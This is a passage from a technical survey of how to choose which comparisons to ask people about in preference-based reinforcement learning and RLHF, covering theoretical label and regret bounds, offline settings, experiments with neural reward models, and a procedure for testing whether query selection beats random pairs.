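PR-LSVI also adds noise and compares each policy with its predecessor, but it does its own planning and works only in linear MDPs. RPO needs only a solver that finds a near-optimal policy for any given reward. It doesn't have to estimate any policy's expected features, because its design matrix uses the trajectories the agent ran.

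A random draw is good enough because it often lies far enough out in a useful direction. The proof requires the improvement over the opponent under the drawn reward to be at least as large as under any reward in the confidence ellipsoid, with rewards measured relative to the ellipsoid's center. This happens whenever the draw lies at least one standard deviation out along a particular direction, which has a probability of about 16% for a normal variable. The proof uses a more conservative 8.6%, or about one round in twelve.

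Random sampling makes the regret bound depend more strongly on the number of features. A draw in $d$ dimensions is typically about $\sqrt d$ times as far from the center as the edge of the ellipsoid, so the agent acts on more extreme rewards than it would with an exact search. In the setting of Efroni and colleagues, random sampling similarly raises the regret bound over $K$ episodes from $SAH\sqrt K$ to $(SA)^{3/2}H\sqrt K$.

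Up to logarithmic factors, RPO's regret and the number of labels the exploring version needs for a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best are

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\lesssim\sqrt{\kappa d^3T}\qquad\text{and}\qquad N\lesssim\frac{\kappa d^3}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The regret bound is smaller than the main term of PR-LSVI's bound by a factor of $d^{3/2}$, or about 89 with 20 features. The exploring version can have large regret while it learns because it is designed to try policies that may be terrible.

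Schlaginhaufen and colleagues have this version ask for a label in every round, but it doesn't need to, because with the distribution centered on zero, the answers affect neither the draws nor the policies. The agent could collect every pair first and send them all out for labeling at once, as REGIME does, and then compute the fits that go into the average.

### Labels and rollouts compared

The table compares the label bounds of REGIME and RPO's exploring version for 20 features. It leaves out the common factor $1/\epsilon^2$, constants, episode length and the bounds on features and weights.

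| Method | κ = 5.1 (gaps up to 1) | κ = 150 (gaps up to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| REGIME, $\kappa^2d^2$ | 10,300 | 9.0 million |
| RPO, $\kappa d^3$ | 40,700 | 1.2 million |

RPO's advantage over REGIME is that it is computationally feasible. Its better dependence on κ comes from its tighter confidence set, not from the random draws. Using the same set in REGIME's proof should give a bound of about $\kappa d^2/\epsilon^2$, which is 20 times smaller than RPO's bound here.

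Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compare their bound with $(S^2Ad+\kappa^2d^2)/\epsilon^2$ for REGIME. Zhan and colleagues give that figure for rollouts, and their label count doesn't depend on the number of states. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 20 features and $\kappa = 5.1$, the rollout figure is about 200 million and the label count is 10,300, each divided by $\epsilon^2$. The comparison therefore makes REGIME appear to need far more labels from people than it does.

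RPO's bound also omits the rollouts its solver uses. In the theory, the solver must come within $1/\sqrt T$ of the best policy in each of $T$ rounds. If it starts from scratch each round in a problem with finitely many states, it needs on the order of $SA\,T$ episodes per round and $SA\,T^2$ in total, ignoring episode length. In the same example with $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is more than $10^{17}$ episodes, compared with about $2\times10^{10}$ for REGIME. The agent can avoid most of these episodes by learning the transitions once and solving every sampled reward in the learned model. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues mention reward-free exploration as a theoretically efficient option, but leave open whether it works in practice.

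The two papers also define κ over different ranges. RPO's analysis uses discounted rewards, where each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and defines κ over every gap that the caps on features and weights permit. With both caps at 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, gaps can reach 20 and κ is about 485 million, even if no two real trajectories differ by that much.

### Asking in batches

RPO as written asks about every pair and waits for an answer each time. LRPO-OD, short for lazy randomized preference optimization with optimal design, changes both:

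1. **Fix an opponent.** Fit the weights, and use the best policy for them as the opponent for the whole batch.
2. **Collect pairs without asking.** Keep drawing rewards around the same fit. Run the best policy for each draw against the opponent and store the two trajectories.
3. **Close the batch.** Keep a matrix $W$, which is what the design matrix would be if people had labeled every stored pair. Stop collecting once its determinant has grown by a factor of more than $1+C$ since the batch began.
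4. **Choose queries greedily.** Add the stored pair that raises the determinant of the actual design matrix $V$ the most, and repeat. The same pair can come up more than once.
5. **Stop early.** Finish when $\det V$ reaches $\det W$, or when there are as many queries as stored pairs.
6. **Ask** all the chosen queries at once and start the next batch.

Waiting for the determinant to grow is called a lazy update, an idea from work on linear bandits. Efroni and colleagues use it to save computing time, because preparing new correlated noise for $SA$ weights takes on the order of $(SA)^3$ operations. In LRPO-OD it saves labelers from waiting, but the solver still has to run in every round.

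Since each batch multiplies the determinant by more than $1+C$, the elliptical potential argument limits the number of batches. For trajectories with discounted feature totals of length at most $\sqrt\lambda$, the limit is

$$\frac{d}{\log(1+C)}\log\Big(1+\frac Td\Big).$$

With 20 features, 10,000 rounds and $C=1$, labelers wait for at most 179 batches instead of 10,000 separate queries. Setting $C=9$ lowers the maximum to 54 batches. The regret bound grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+C}$, which is 1.4 for $C=1$ and 3.2 for $C=9$.

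The selection step saves labels when some pairs are more informative than others. Suppose there are two features, the design matrix starts at 100 times the identity, and $C = 1$. The agent collects 40 pairs that differ by one unit along feature 1 and 11 that differ by two units along feature 2. Labeling them all would raise the determinant from 10,000 to 20,160, so the batch closes.

| Queries | Labels | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Determinant | Largest squared norm |
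|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair once | 51 | 140 | 144 | 20,160 | 0.028 |
| Greedy choice | 26 | 100 | 204 | 20,400 | 0.020 |

A two-unit difference adds four times as much to the matrix as a one-unit difference, so the greedy rule uses all 26 labels on feature 2, with two or three labels for each of the 11 pairs. This halves the number of labels and still gives a more precise estimate of the most uncertain comparison. If all 51 pairs had shared the same feature difference, the greedy rule would not have reduced the number of labels needed.

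However, the determinant doesn't account for how predictable the answers are. If each unit of feature 2 adds 2 points of reward, each of those pairs has a reward gap of 4, and the 26 labels might provide less information than the 51 would have. Weighting pairs by their estimated slopes would correct for this, provided the stopping rule uses the same weights.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove only that batching and selection leave the regret bound the same up to constants, not that LRPO-OD needs fewer labels than RPO. In the worst case, any algorithm needs about $T$ labels to achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$. In one step of the proof, they claim that the chosen queries raise the determinant to about 1.6 times that of the full batch. This doesn't follow, because selection stops as soon as the two determinants are equal, and the greedy guarantee applies only to the logarithm of the determinant.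 The greedy rule could even use up its allowance before the determinants are equal. If that happens, a designer can make up the shortfall by labeling every pair in the batch once.

LRPO-OD searches only the pairs it has collected, so it avoids the problem Schacht and colleagues raise with this kind of selection, which is that it has to search an exponentially large set of trajectories. Its limitation is that it can't choose a comparison that its random draws never produced.

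Their own method, ED-PBRL, plans how often a set of policies should visit each state to maximize the expected information. The gate example shows why this can be easier. The average squared difference is 1 for left turns and 1.44 for right turns, so right is better at each gate whatever the robot does at the other. Schacht and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and known transitions, their objective is concave, so a solver can find the global optimum. But the method needs a person to choose among the options at every step, so a hundred episodes of 20 steps require 2,000 answers.

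### The Cartpole experiment

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the algorithms on Cartpole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. They generated the labels from the task's built-in reward function and used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, as the solver. Each of the 10 runs had at most 150 labels, from 30 rounds with five trajectory pairs and 30 PPO steps per round. A run took under three minutes on one desktop computer.

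RPO, the lazy version without query selection, and LRPO-OD all came close to the performance of PPO trained on the true reward. LRPO-OD reached the highest reward with what the researchers call significantly fewer queries, though they plot the difference without giving a number. The exploring versions performed poorly during training but also ended up with good policies, and LRPO-OD again used the fewest queries.

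The result shows that the whole procedure runs with an ordinary solver, even one without the accuracy guarantee that the theory assumes. It is weaker evidence that choosing queries well helps, because the researchers compared only their own three versions. Good selection may explain the result, or Cartpole may not require 150 labels. Testing a version that labels an equally large random subset of each batch would distinguish these explanations. The labels also came from the reward that the agent was trying to learn, so the test didn't include the kinds of mistakes people make. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues call for tests with harder tasks and real feedback.

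RPO uses 150 labels, whereas PPO with the true reward uses 4.9 million reward values. But if every PPO step collects the same amount of data in both cases, RPO runs the simulator for about 88 million steps, 18 times as many as PPO with the true reward. Running more steps to save labels makes sense in a fast simulator but would be a very poor choice on a physical robot.

### When no new rollouts are possible

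Sometimes the agent can't run anything at all. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of intensive care, where trying out treatments to see what happens could kill patients. The designer has a fixed pool of recorded trajectories and can only choose what to ask about them. Leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic terms, Pace and colleagues bound the suboptimality by

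$$HR_{\max}C_T\sqrt{\frac{\log\mathcal N_T}{N_o}} + 2\alpha\kappa C_R\sqrt{\frac{\log\mathcal N_R}{N_p}}.$$

Here $N_o$ is the number of recorded steps, $N_p$ is the number of labels, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest total reward. $\mathcal N_T$ and $\mathcal N_R$ measure the size of the transition and reward classes. $C_T$ and $C_R$ are large when the pool covers the best policy poorly. The factor $\alpha$ is 1 for random pairs and at most 1 for the most uncertain pairs, so choosing queries may bring a saving, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

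More labels reduce the reward error but not the transition error, because labels contain no information about what would have happened after an action that nobody recorded. The guarantee for *OPRIDE* with purely offline queries has a similar error term, which depends on the pool's coverage and size but not on the number of queries.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, measure coverage by a ratio $C_{sa}$. It is how often the best policy takes an action in a given state divided by how often the recorded behavior did, at the state and action where this is largest. The delivery robot's best policy squeezes past somebody on half its trips. If the robot did so on only one recorded trip in a hundred, $C_{sa}$ is at least 50. If it never did, $C_{sa}$ is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

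Ren and Xie's algorithm needs on the order of $H^4C_{sa}/\epsilon^2$ labeled pairs, multiplied by constants that depend on the choice curve. For trajectories with numerical scores, they prove that no method can improve on $H^4/\epsilon^2$ in the worst case, even if $C_{sa}$ is at most 2 and the transitions are deterministic. When there is a reward at every step, the known lower bound is $H^3/\epsilon^2$. They draw their pairs at random, so their results don't show how many labels a better choice of queries would save.

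With a linear reward, the pool's feature differences have to determine the comparisons between the candidate policies, but the pool doesn't need to contain every trajectory worth comparing. Suppose the delivery robot's pool contains only lawn crossings and trips on which it never left the depot. Every informative pair has $x = (1,3,0)$ or its negative, so the answers determine only that a delivery across the lawn is worth 0.5 points. If a close pass is worth −1 point, the path is the better route when the delivery is worth 2 points and each grass step −0.5, but the lawn is better when the delivery is worth 0.5 and each grass step 0. No queries from this pool can distinguish these two rewards. The designer can check for this problem before paying for any labels by testing whether the difference in expected features between two candidate policies is a linear combination of differences in the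 pool.

Covering each action separately can still be far from enough when success requires getting every step right. Ren and Xie consider tasks in which a trajectory is worth 1 if all its steps succeed and 0 otherwise. If each step has two possible actions and the recorded behavior picks one at random, it takes the right action half the time, so $C_{sa}$ is only 2, but all $H$ steps succeed in only one of every $2^H$ trajectories on average. They prove that getting within 1/8 of the best policy can take at least $2^{H-2}$ trajectories, or about 262,000 for 20 steps. Choosing the pairs well can't lower this number, because a learner that knew every outcome in the pool could simulate the answer to any comparison. Before labeling such a pool, the designer should check that it contains some successes.

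Pace and colleagues' own method, Sim-OPRL, makes better use of a pool that contains the right moves but not the right trajectories. It learns a transition model from the pool and uses it to simulate policies that could still be the best. People compare the simulated trajectories, and the method then returns the policy with the best worst-case value over all plausible transition models and rewards. In their experiments, this worked better than having people compare the recorded trajectories. They also conclude that ruling out candidate policies uses labels more efficiently than learning as much as possible about the reward, which counts against applying D-optimality to a whole pool.

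Simulation can join recorded moves into new trajectories, but its result for any unrecorded move is a guess. A labeler who prefers the simulated trajectory confirms only that the guessed result would be good, not that it would happen. If the best candidate policies depend on unrecorded moves, the designer has to collect new rollouts or restrict the agent to policies that the pool covers.

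## What experiments with neural reward models show

Most of the proved bounds assume a linear reward or a function class with a small eluder dimension, and an ordinary neural network meets neither condition. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether choosing queries helps when the reward model is a neural network. The results so far range from no gain over random pairs to better accuracy with an eighth of the labels.

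### Rules based on uncertainty

In 2017, Sadigh and others proposed volume removal, a rule for choosing which questions a robot asks. The robot keeps a probability distribution over reward weights and asks the question that should rule out the most weights, whichever way the person answers. In effect, it picks a pair of trajectories for which the prediction, averaged over that distribution, is fifty-fifty. A trajectory paired with itself meets this criterion perfectly, so the rule can end up asking people to compare two copies of the same trajectory, as Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*.

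They use information gain instead. For an answer $q$ and reward parameters $w$, it is

$$I(q; w) = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q\mid w)\big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy in bits. The first term is high if the learner can't predict the answer. The second is high if even someone who knew the reward couldn't predict it, so subtracting it removes questions that are merely hard.

Suppose half of the plausible rewards give the path a 90% chance of beating the lawn, and the other half give it a 10% chance. The average prediction is 50%, so $H(q)$ is 1 bit. Knowing the reward would reduce the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. If every plausible reward predicts 50%, $H(q)$ is still 1 bit, but the gain is zero.

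A neural network doesn't provide a convenient distribution over $w$, so researchers train an ensemble and use its disagreement instead, as Christiano and colleagues did. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes two rules from PEBBLE, a 2021 algorithm by Lee and others. One picks the pairs on which the ensemble disagrees most, and the other picks those whose predicted answer has the highest entropy. The entropy rule leaves out the second term of the information gain, so it can't distinguish the two cases in the example.

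### Information gain against random pairs

Bıyık and colleagues tested information gain in three simulated tasks. A car had to react to another car cutting in front of it, a robot had to knock a falling capsule into a basket, and a three-link swimmer had to move across a plane. Their reward model was a Gaussian process, which can fit nonlinear rewards like a neural network can, and also gives a variance for every prediction.

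The researchers generated a set of trajectories with random actions and drew both the information-gain queries and the random pairs from it. A simulated labeler with a quadratic reward gave noisy answers to up to 200 queries. The model learned considerably faster from information-gain queries than from random pairs in all three tasks.

The size of this advantage depends on the test set. Random actions mostly produce dull trajectories, such as a car edging back and forth. Bıyık and colleagues therefore tested on a set thinned so that any two trajectories differed by at least a minimum amount. They warn that if the test set is too large, it fills with dull trajectories, and random querying looks as good as active querying or better. Likewise, in the earlier pool with one rare direction, random sampling slightly beat an even split when errors were weighted by how common each kind of pair was.

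The right test set depends on where the pairs come from. No deployed car will drive at random, so there is little reason to weight dull trajectories by how often random actions produce them. But the frequency of a chatbot prompt reflects how often users send it, so a test that ignores frequency would overstate the benefit of asking for comparisons on unusual prompts.

### Learning only what changes the decision

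Information gain about $w$ treats all uncertainty about the reward as equally worth removing. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that this wastes queries, because many different parameters lead to the same behavior. They let the designer choose a function $f(w, w')$ that measures how well the rewards with parameters $w$ and $w'$ agree on whatever matters. Write $p_w(q)$ for the chance of answer $q$ to a given question if $w$ is correct. The learner then asks the question that maximizes

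$$\sum_{q}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[f(w,w')\,p_w(q)\,p_{w'}(q)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[p_w(q)\big]}.$$

This is the expected agreement between two rewards drawn from the learner's beliefs after it receives the answer. All the expectations use the learner's beliefs from before the question, so it can score every candidate query with one set of samples.

Suppose the delivery robot is unsure whether the penalty for grass is high or low, which determines its best route. It is also unsure whether its owner dislikes gravel, but no useful route has any. All four combinations are equally likely. The robot can ask about either, and the answer is right 90% of the time. Each question has an information gain of 0.53 bits. Let $f$ be 1 if two rewards lead to the same best route and 0 otherwise. The expected value of $f$ starts at 0.5. A question about grass raises it to $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and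 a question about gravel leaves it at 0.5.

Ellis and colleagues tested several choices of $f$ in three settings where the learner asked its questions in one domain and used the reward in another. In a simulated feeding task, it asked about one model of robot arm and then predicted preferences for another. In a text task, it asked about comments from a pet health forum and then judged comments from a philosophy forum. Their rules beat information gain in all three settings, by up to 85%. The experiments used simulated answers and didn't compare the rules with choosing pairs at random.

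The $f$ designed for the evaluation metric didn't always score best on it. In the text task, a rule built to predict individual answers eventually did better on rankings than a rule built to match them. Ellis and colleagues suggest that choosing queries one at a time may be the cause, since a greedy rule doesn't plan for later questions.

A simpler way to focus the questions is to make one side of every pair the trajectory that currently looks best. Bıyık and colleagues tested this rule in their three tasks, with finding the best trajectory as the only goal. The restricted rule came closest to the best trajectory when there were few answers, and it needed much less computing time than full information gain. Full information gain sometimes overtook it, but only after many queries. Choosing pairs at random did much worse.

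### OPRIDE and the failure of plain disagreement

*OPRIDE* applies this idea to neural networks and stored data. After each answer, the algorithm trains several reward networks on resampled answers and then a value function $V_i$ for each of them. The next query is the pair of clips that maximizes

$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|.$$

Value disagreement measures how much two value functions differ on the gap in value between two clips. Unlike disagreement between rewards, it takes good future behavior into account. For example, two reward networks may give very different rewards to a clip of a robot in flower beds that no sensible route crosses. The corresponding values differ less, because both are calculated as if the robot will leave the flowers as soon as it can.

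The algorithm received ten answers per task on Meta-World, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm. The next table shows the final policy's score on seven tasks. The three columns differ only in how the learner picked its ten queries. The training method is the same in all three, including a lower discount factor where the value functions disagree.

| Task | Random | Ensemble disagreement | OPRIDE's rule |
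|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| Button press, wall | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Door close | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| Faucet close | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| Peg insertion | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Reach | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| Sweep | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 56.8 | 83.5 |

Choosing comparisons by disagreement scored worse than choosing them at random on four of the seven tasks, and slightly worse on average. OPRIDE's rule scored highest on every task. However, its lead over random selection was only half a point on the button task, and about two thirds of its total lead came from peg insertion and sweeping.

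Ten answers are very few for training a network, so the ensemble's disagreement at that stage may mostly reflect its random starting weights. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well choosing comparisons by disagreement works with thousands of labels. It does show that a designer can't assume an uncertainty-based rule will do at least as well as random selection.

Offline algorithms stay close to the recorded behavior and can do well whatever the reward is, so policies were also trained on rewards that contained no information about the task, or the wrong information. On the push task, a reward of zero everywhere scored 57.5, compared with 59.1 for OPRIDE and 10.6 for an earlier method that selects comparisons by disagreement. On soccer, the true reward with its sign flipped scored 44.0, and OPRIDE scored 45.4. High scores on these two tasks are therefore not evidence that the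 agent learned anything from the labels.

On sweep, the zero reward gave a score of 29.0 and ten random queries gave 28.7, so the random labels apparently didn't help the policy, and labels chosen by disagreement made it worse. OPRIDE scored 78.5, which looks much more impressive next to these scores than it would alone.

### Creating more informative pairs

A selection rule can only choose from the pairs in its pool. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to decide what the robot does as well as what people compare. The agent trains ensembles for the reward, the environment and future value. It plans toward behavior that has high predicted reward or on which the ensembles disagree. It then ranks pairs of the resulting clips from its whole memory, instead of a small random batch, and picks those that combine high predicted reward with high uncertainty.

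On ten Meta-World tasks, with answers computed from the built-in reward, the agent's success rate averaged 76.1% over training. A version without the uncertainty terms or the query rule averaged 62.6%, and two earlier methods that don't learn a model of the environment averaged 60.8% and 61.6%.

Removing only the query rule lowered the average success rate from 76.1% to 69.3%, about half of the gap to the stripped-down version. Success fell on all ten tasks, but more than a third of the total drop came from the task of sweeping an object into a hole. Nabail and colleagues ran only five to fifteen repetitions per task, and some of their standard errors exceed ten points, so the average is more reliable than the result for any one task.

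They also replaced their query rule with two older ones on several hard tasks, and both did worse. On a door-opening task, selection by entropy had a success rate of 0.1%, compared with about 71% for the full method.

Tung and colleagues go further and change the environment too. Their method, CRED, keeps a distribution over the weights of a linear reward and builds each query in four steps:

1. **Sample rewards.** Draw many weight vectors from the distribution and keep a few that point in very different directions.
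2. **Plan for each.** Find the best trajectory for each of these rewards.
3. **Compare the plans.** Compute the information gain of every pair and keep the best one.
4. **Vary the setting.** Repeat steps 1 to 3 in other imagined environments, for example with different terrain on the streets, and ask about the most informative pair overall.

Each trajectory in such a query is the best one for some plausible reward, so the answer is relevant to choosing a policy. REGIME's comparison of a robot crossing the lawn with one that never leaves the depot could arise here only if the owner might want the robot to stay at the depot.

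In simulations with ten artificial users, CRED's estimated rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.998 in a lunar landing game, 0.979 in a task of carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and 0.906 in street navigation. CRED did better than choosing pairs by information gain from a set of random trajectories. In navigation, an alternative that combined randomly chosen environments with random trajectories did about as well as CRED.

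That tie disappeared when people answered the questions. Twenty-five participants each answered six queries per task for each method. In navigation, the median correlation with the true reward was 0.78 for CRED and 0.57 for the random alternative. The random trajectories didn't have to reach the goal, which gave the algorithm more variety but left people with odd routes to judge. Participants rated the ease of choosing at 6 out of 7 for CRED and 4.5 for the random alternative. A simulated labeler computes a reward for any trajectory, however odd, so the simulation couldn't reveal this problem.

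To compute a correlation, the experimenters told participants what to prefer, such as avoiding asphalt. The study therefore shows that people could communicate an assigned preference through these queries, which may be easier than working out their own.

### Choosing prompts for a language model

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* constructs a case in which picking prompts uniformly at random fails. There are $N$ prompts, each with a good and a bad response. The feature difference between the two responses is $(1, 0)$ on $N-1$ of the prompts and $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ on the remaining one. The true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the good response is better by $\alpha/2$ on every prompt.

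A learner that samples far fewer than $N$ prompts will probably miss the unusual one. If $\alpha$ is large, all its labels will favor the good response. The best fit of the permitted length is then $(\alpha, 0)$, which predicts a gap of $-\alpha/2$ on the unusual prompt, so the learner picks the bad response there. With 10,000 prompts, 100 labels and $\alpha = 2\log 9{,}999$, this happens at least 98% of the time, and the loss on the unusual prompt is 9.2 points.

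The example is correct, but its importance depends on how loss is measured. The proof uses the loss on the worst prompt. If users send all 10,000 prompts equally often, the average loss is less than 0.001 points per prompt, and random sampling does very well. The argument matters when a bad answer to a rare prompt can do serious harm, such as a request for medical advice among thousands of requests for recipes.

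The paper's algorithm, APO, computes features with a fixed encoder, keeps a design matrix, and asks about the prompts and responses with the largest norm. An experiment on movie reviews used GPT-2 as the reward model and a sentiment classifier as the labeler. From a pool of 5,000 pairs, the 250 that APO chose gave a more accurate reward model than 2,000 random ones. In comparisons of outputs, a language model trained on a reward learned from 500 chosen labels beat one trained on a reward learned from 2,000 random labels 60% of the time.

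With Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, APO won by the same margin on a dialogue data set when both methods had 2,000 labels. But the researchers had built that training pool to contain more pairs with nearly equal rewards than the original data, and they say careful selection matters more in such a pool. The gain might be smaller on a pool with the original mix of pairs. Neither experiment collected new answers from people.

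### Personalizing images

Schacht and colleagues tested their design method, ED-PBRL, on learning one user's taste in pictures. Four policies each build a prompt in six steps by adding words from a fixed vocabulary. At every step, an image generator makes an image from each of the four unfinished prompts, and the user picks the best one. The reward is linear in features from CLIP, a network that maps text and images to comparable vectors.

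With simulated users whose taste matched a phrase such as "bright sunshine", the method recovered the weights with fewer queries than random exploration did. In a second test, the language model GPT-4.1-mini chose images to fit ten styles, from watercolor to cyberpunk. After 50 episodes, or 300 choices, the fitted reward predicted about 60% of new choices, compared with 25% for random guessing among four images.

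The model trained on selected queries was also about 60% accurate after ten episodes, while the model trained on random queries got worse as its data shrank, so good selection helped most when labels were scarcest. The flat curve suggests that something other than the number of labels limited accuracy, such as inconsistent choices or features that miss part of the style. Schacht and colleagues found the same kind of benefit for their simulated users, who had no preferences outside the features.

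### Pairing the best of several responses

Developers of language models often choose pairs without any measure of uncertainty. They sample $N$ responses to a prompt, have a judge pick the best one, and pair it with another response from the same group. When $N = 2$, this produces an ordinary random pair. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what a reward model learns from such data.

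In the simplest version, the rejected response is an independent draw. Let $F$ be the share of responses that are no better than a given one. If no single response is very common, the formula gives a fitted reward of about $(N-1)\log F$, plus a constant. The fit therefore ranks responses correctly, but the sizes of the gaps depend on $N$. The gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th is 0.59 for $N = 2$ and 8.8 for $N = 16$, whatever the true difference in quality. A designer who needs the sizes of the gaps, as in the earlier example of a shortcut that risks an accident, can't get them from this kind of data.

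Large gaps make the order of two responses easier to learn because a small error won't reverse it. But with a larger $N$, nearly every pair contains a top response, so few pairs compare mediocre ones. In a synthetic test, larger values of $N$ did better with few pairs and worse with many. At 131,072 pairs, models trained on random pairs were up to ten percentage points more accurate than models trained on pairs that included the best of eight responses.

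On prompts from UltraFeedback, a public data set, the researchers used one reward model as the judge and trained another on its choices. A set of 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 random pairs. Whether that is a saving depends on what one counts:

| | Best of 16 | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Responses to generate | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Comparisons to find the winners | 30,720 | 8,192 |

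Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large $N$ when human labels are scarce, saying that a tournament needs at most $\log_2 N$ comparisons to find the best response, but $\log_2 N$ is the number of rounds. A knockout among 16 responses takes four rounds and 15 comparisons, so if people judge two responses at a time, they must give almost four times as many answers as $\log_2 N$. A large $N$ saves effort only if a person can pick the best of 16 at a glance, which is plausible for images but not for essays. Even then, training on a single pair discards the information that the winner also beat the other 14 responses.

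The mix of responses also affects accuracy. On a safety data set, Pukdee and colleagues found that the learned reward became more accurate when they sampled more low-scoring responses and less accurate when they sampled more high-scoring ones. They attribute this to the position of the boundary between harmful and acceptable responses, which a safety model learns best when many responses fall near it.

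### Why selection goes wrong

A disagreement rule misses errors that all the networks make in the same way, and these are more likely when the networks share most of their weights. OPRIDE's reward networks share every layer except the last to save computing time, so they can't disagree about features that the shared layers never compute. The warning sign of an overconfident ensemble is that the model makes confident mistakes on random pairs while its networks disagree little about them.

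When two trajectories are equally good, people choose between them at random, so a rule that picks pairs with unpredictable answers will keep returning to them. Picking pairs on which an ensemble disagrees only partly solves this, because networks trained on different samples of random answers will also disagree. Labelers can also disagree on a close call between two very different options, which is the most informative kind of query, so low agreement alone doesn't prove there is a problem. It becomes a problem when more answers don't improve predictions on other pairs.

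Similar pairs have similar scores, so a rule that fills a batch with the 20 highest-scoring pairs may choose 20 near-duplicates. APO's practical version can have this problem because it updates the design matrix only after each batch. Suppose there are ten directions, every feature difference has length one, and the design matrix starts at the identity. Twenty copies of one pair raise the log-determinant by 3.0, while two pairs in each direction raise it by 11.0. The greedy rule avoids the repetition by updating the matrix after every selection. In the dialogue experiment, APO was more accurate with 20 batches than with 5 for the same number of labels. Fewer repeats may be part of the reason, but the extra batches may also have meant more training.

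A chosen data set reflects where one reward model was uncertain at one time. Suppose an early model was uncertain about grammar, so people compared hundreds of clumsy sentences. A newer model may score grammar accurately from the start but fail to distinguish a correct proof from a wrong one, and the old labels won't help with that. Random labels also become outdated, because they come from old policies, but their selection doesn't depend on the old reward model's weaknesses. To test for this problem, a designer can train a different kind of model twice, once on the chosen labels and once on the same number of random ones. If the advantage of the chosen labels disappears, it was specific to the model that chose them.

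Simulated labelers usually follow the assumed Bradley–Terry model and make few mistakes. Ellis and colleagues, for example, set the noise so that about 95% of answers were right, whereas a rough estimate for the people who labeled InstructGPT's responses is 84%. By a similarly rough estimate, an answer that is right 95% of the time conveys about twice as much information as one that is right 84% of the time. Real labelers can also depart from the model by judging by regret instead of summed reward, or by wanting different things from one another. If half of them almost always prefer the lawn and half almost always prefer the path, their combined answers look like indifference. An uncertainty rule may then keep selecting this comparison even though it has no single answer.

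In the March 2026 bound of Shi and colleagues for imperfect sources, adding labelers reduces the random part of the regret but not the part that comes from deviations from the model. In the earlier example with 10,000 episodes, both parts were about 100, ignoring constants. Using 16 labelers per pair lowers the random part to about 25, while the other stays at about 100. Beyond a certain point, money is better spent on finding out why labelers deviate than on adding more of them.

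### A checking procedure

A designer who can pay for 1,000 labels, for example, can find out whether selection helps on a particular task by spending part of that budget on a direct comparison.

1. **Run a random control arm.** Spend the first 400 labels on 200 chosen pairs and 200 random pairs from the same pool. Mix them together so that labelers can't tell which is which, and train the two reward models in the same way. The baseline has to be truly random. CRED's baseline of random trajectories still picked its pairs by information gain, so beating it doesn't show how much that rule adds.

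2. **Repeat some queries.** Show about 40 pairs from each arm a second time to the same person, with the two options swapped, and also to somebody else. If people contradict themselves, the pair is hard or they are tired. If they are consistent but disagree with each other, they want different things, and a single reward can't represent them all. Recording the time per answer also shows whether the chosen pairs take more effort, in which case the fair comparison is per hour instead of per label.

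3. **Measure held-out likelihood.** Set aside random pairs that neither arm uses for training, and compute the average log loss of both models on people's answers. A coin flip scores 0.69. Log loss is more useful than accuracy because it also punishes overconfidence. Following Bıyık and colleagues, the designer can test on a second set of deliberately varied pairs. If the chosen queries help only on the varied set, they are teaching the model about rare cases, which may or may not be what the designer wants.

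4. **Measure policy value per label.** Train a policy on each reward model at several label counts, such as 50, 100 and 200, and score the policies with people or with a trusted measure of success. Add a policy trained on a reward of zero, as the researchers behind OPRIDE did. The most useful result is how many random labels it takes to match a given number of chosen ones. Rollouts and computing time belong in the same table, since an agent may run its simulator for millions of extra steps to save a few hundred answers.

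The held-out set has to be large enough to detect a realistic difference. If two models disagree on 20% of the test pairs, 1,000 pairs give a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points for the difference in accuracy. With 100 pairs it is 4.5 points, too large to detect most of the gains a designer could hope for. A project with only 1,000 labels can't set aside that many for testing, so it may have to reuse a test set from earlier work or settle for detecting only large differences.

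Policy scores are noisier still. If the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two arms has a standard error of 6.3 points with five runs per arm and 2.5 points with 32. Retraining on the same labels is easier than collecting new ones, but it doesn't show how much the result depends on which labels the designer collected. Resampling the labels for each run gives at least a rough idea of this.

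The two arms and the repeated queries use about 560 of the 1,000 labels, and the held-out pairs need labels too. If the chosen queries are clearly better, the designer can use most of the remaining labels on them and keep a small share for random queries to catch later failures. If the two arms tie, random selection is better because it is simpler, lets everyone label at the same time, and produces data that any later model can use.
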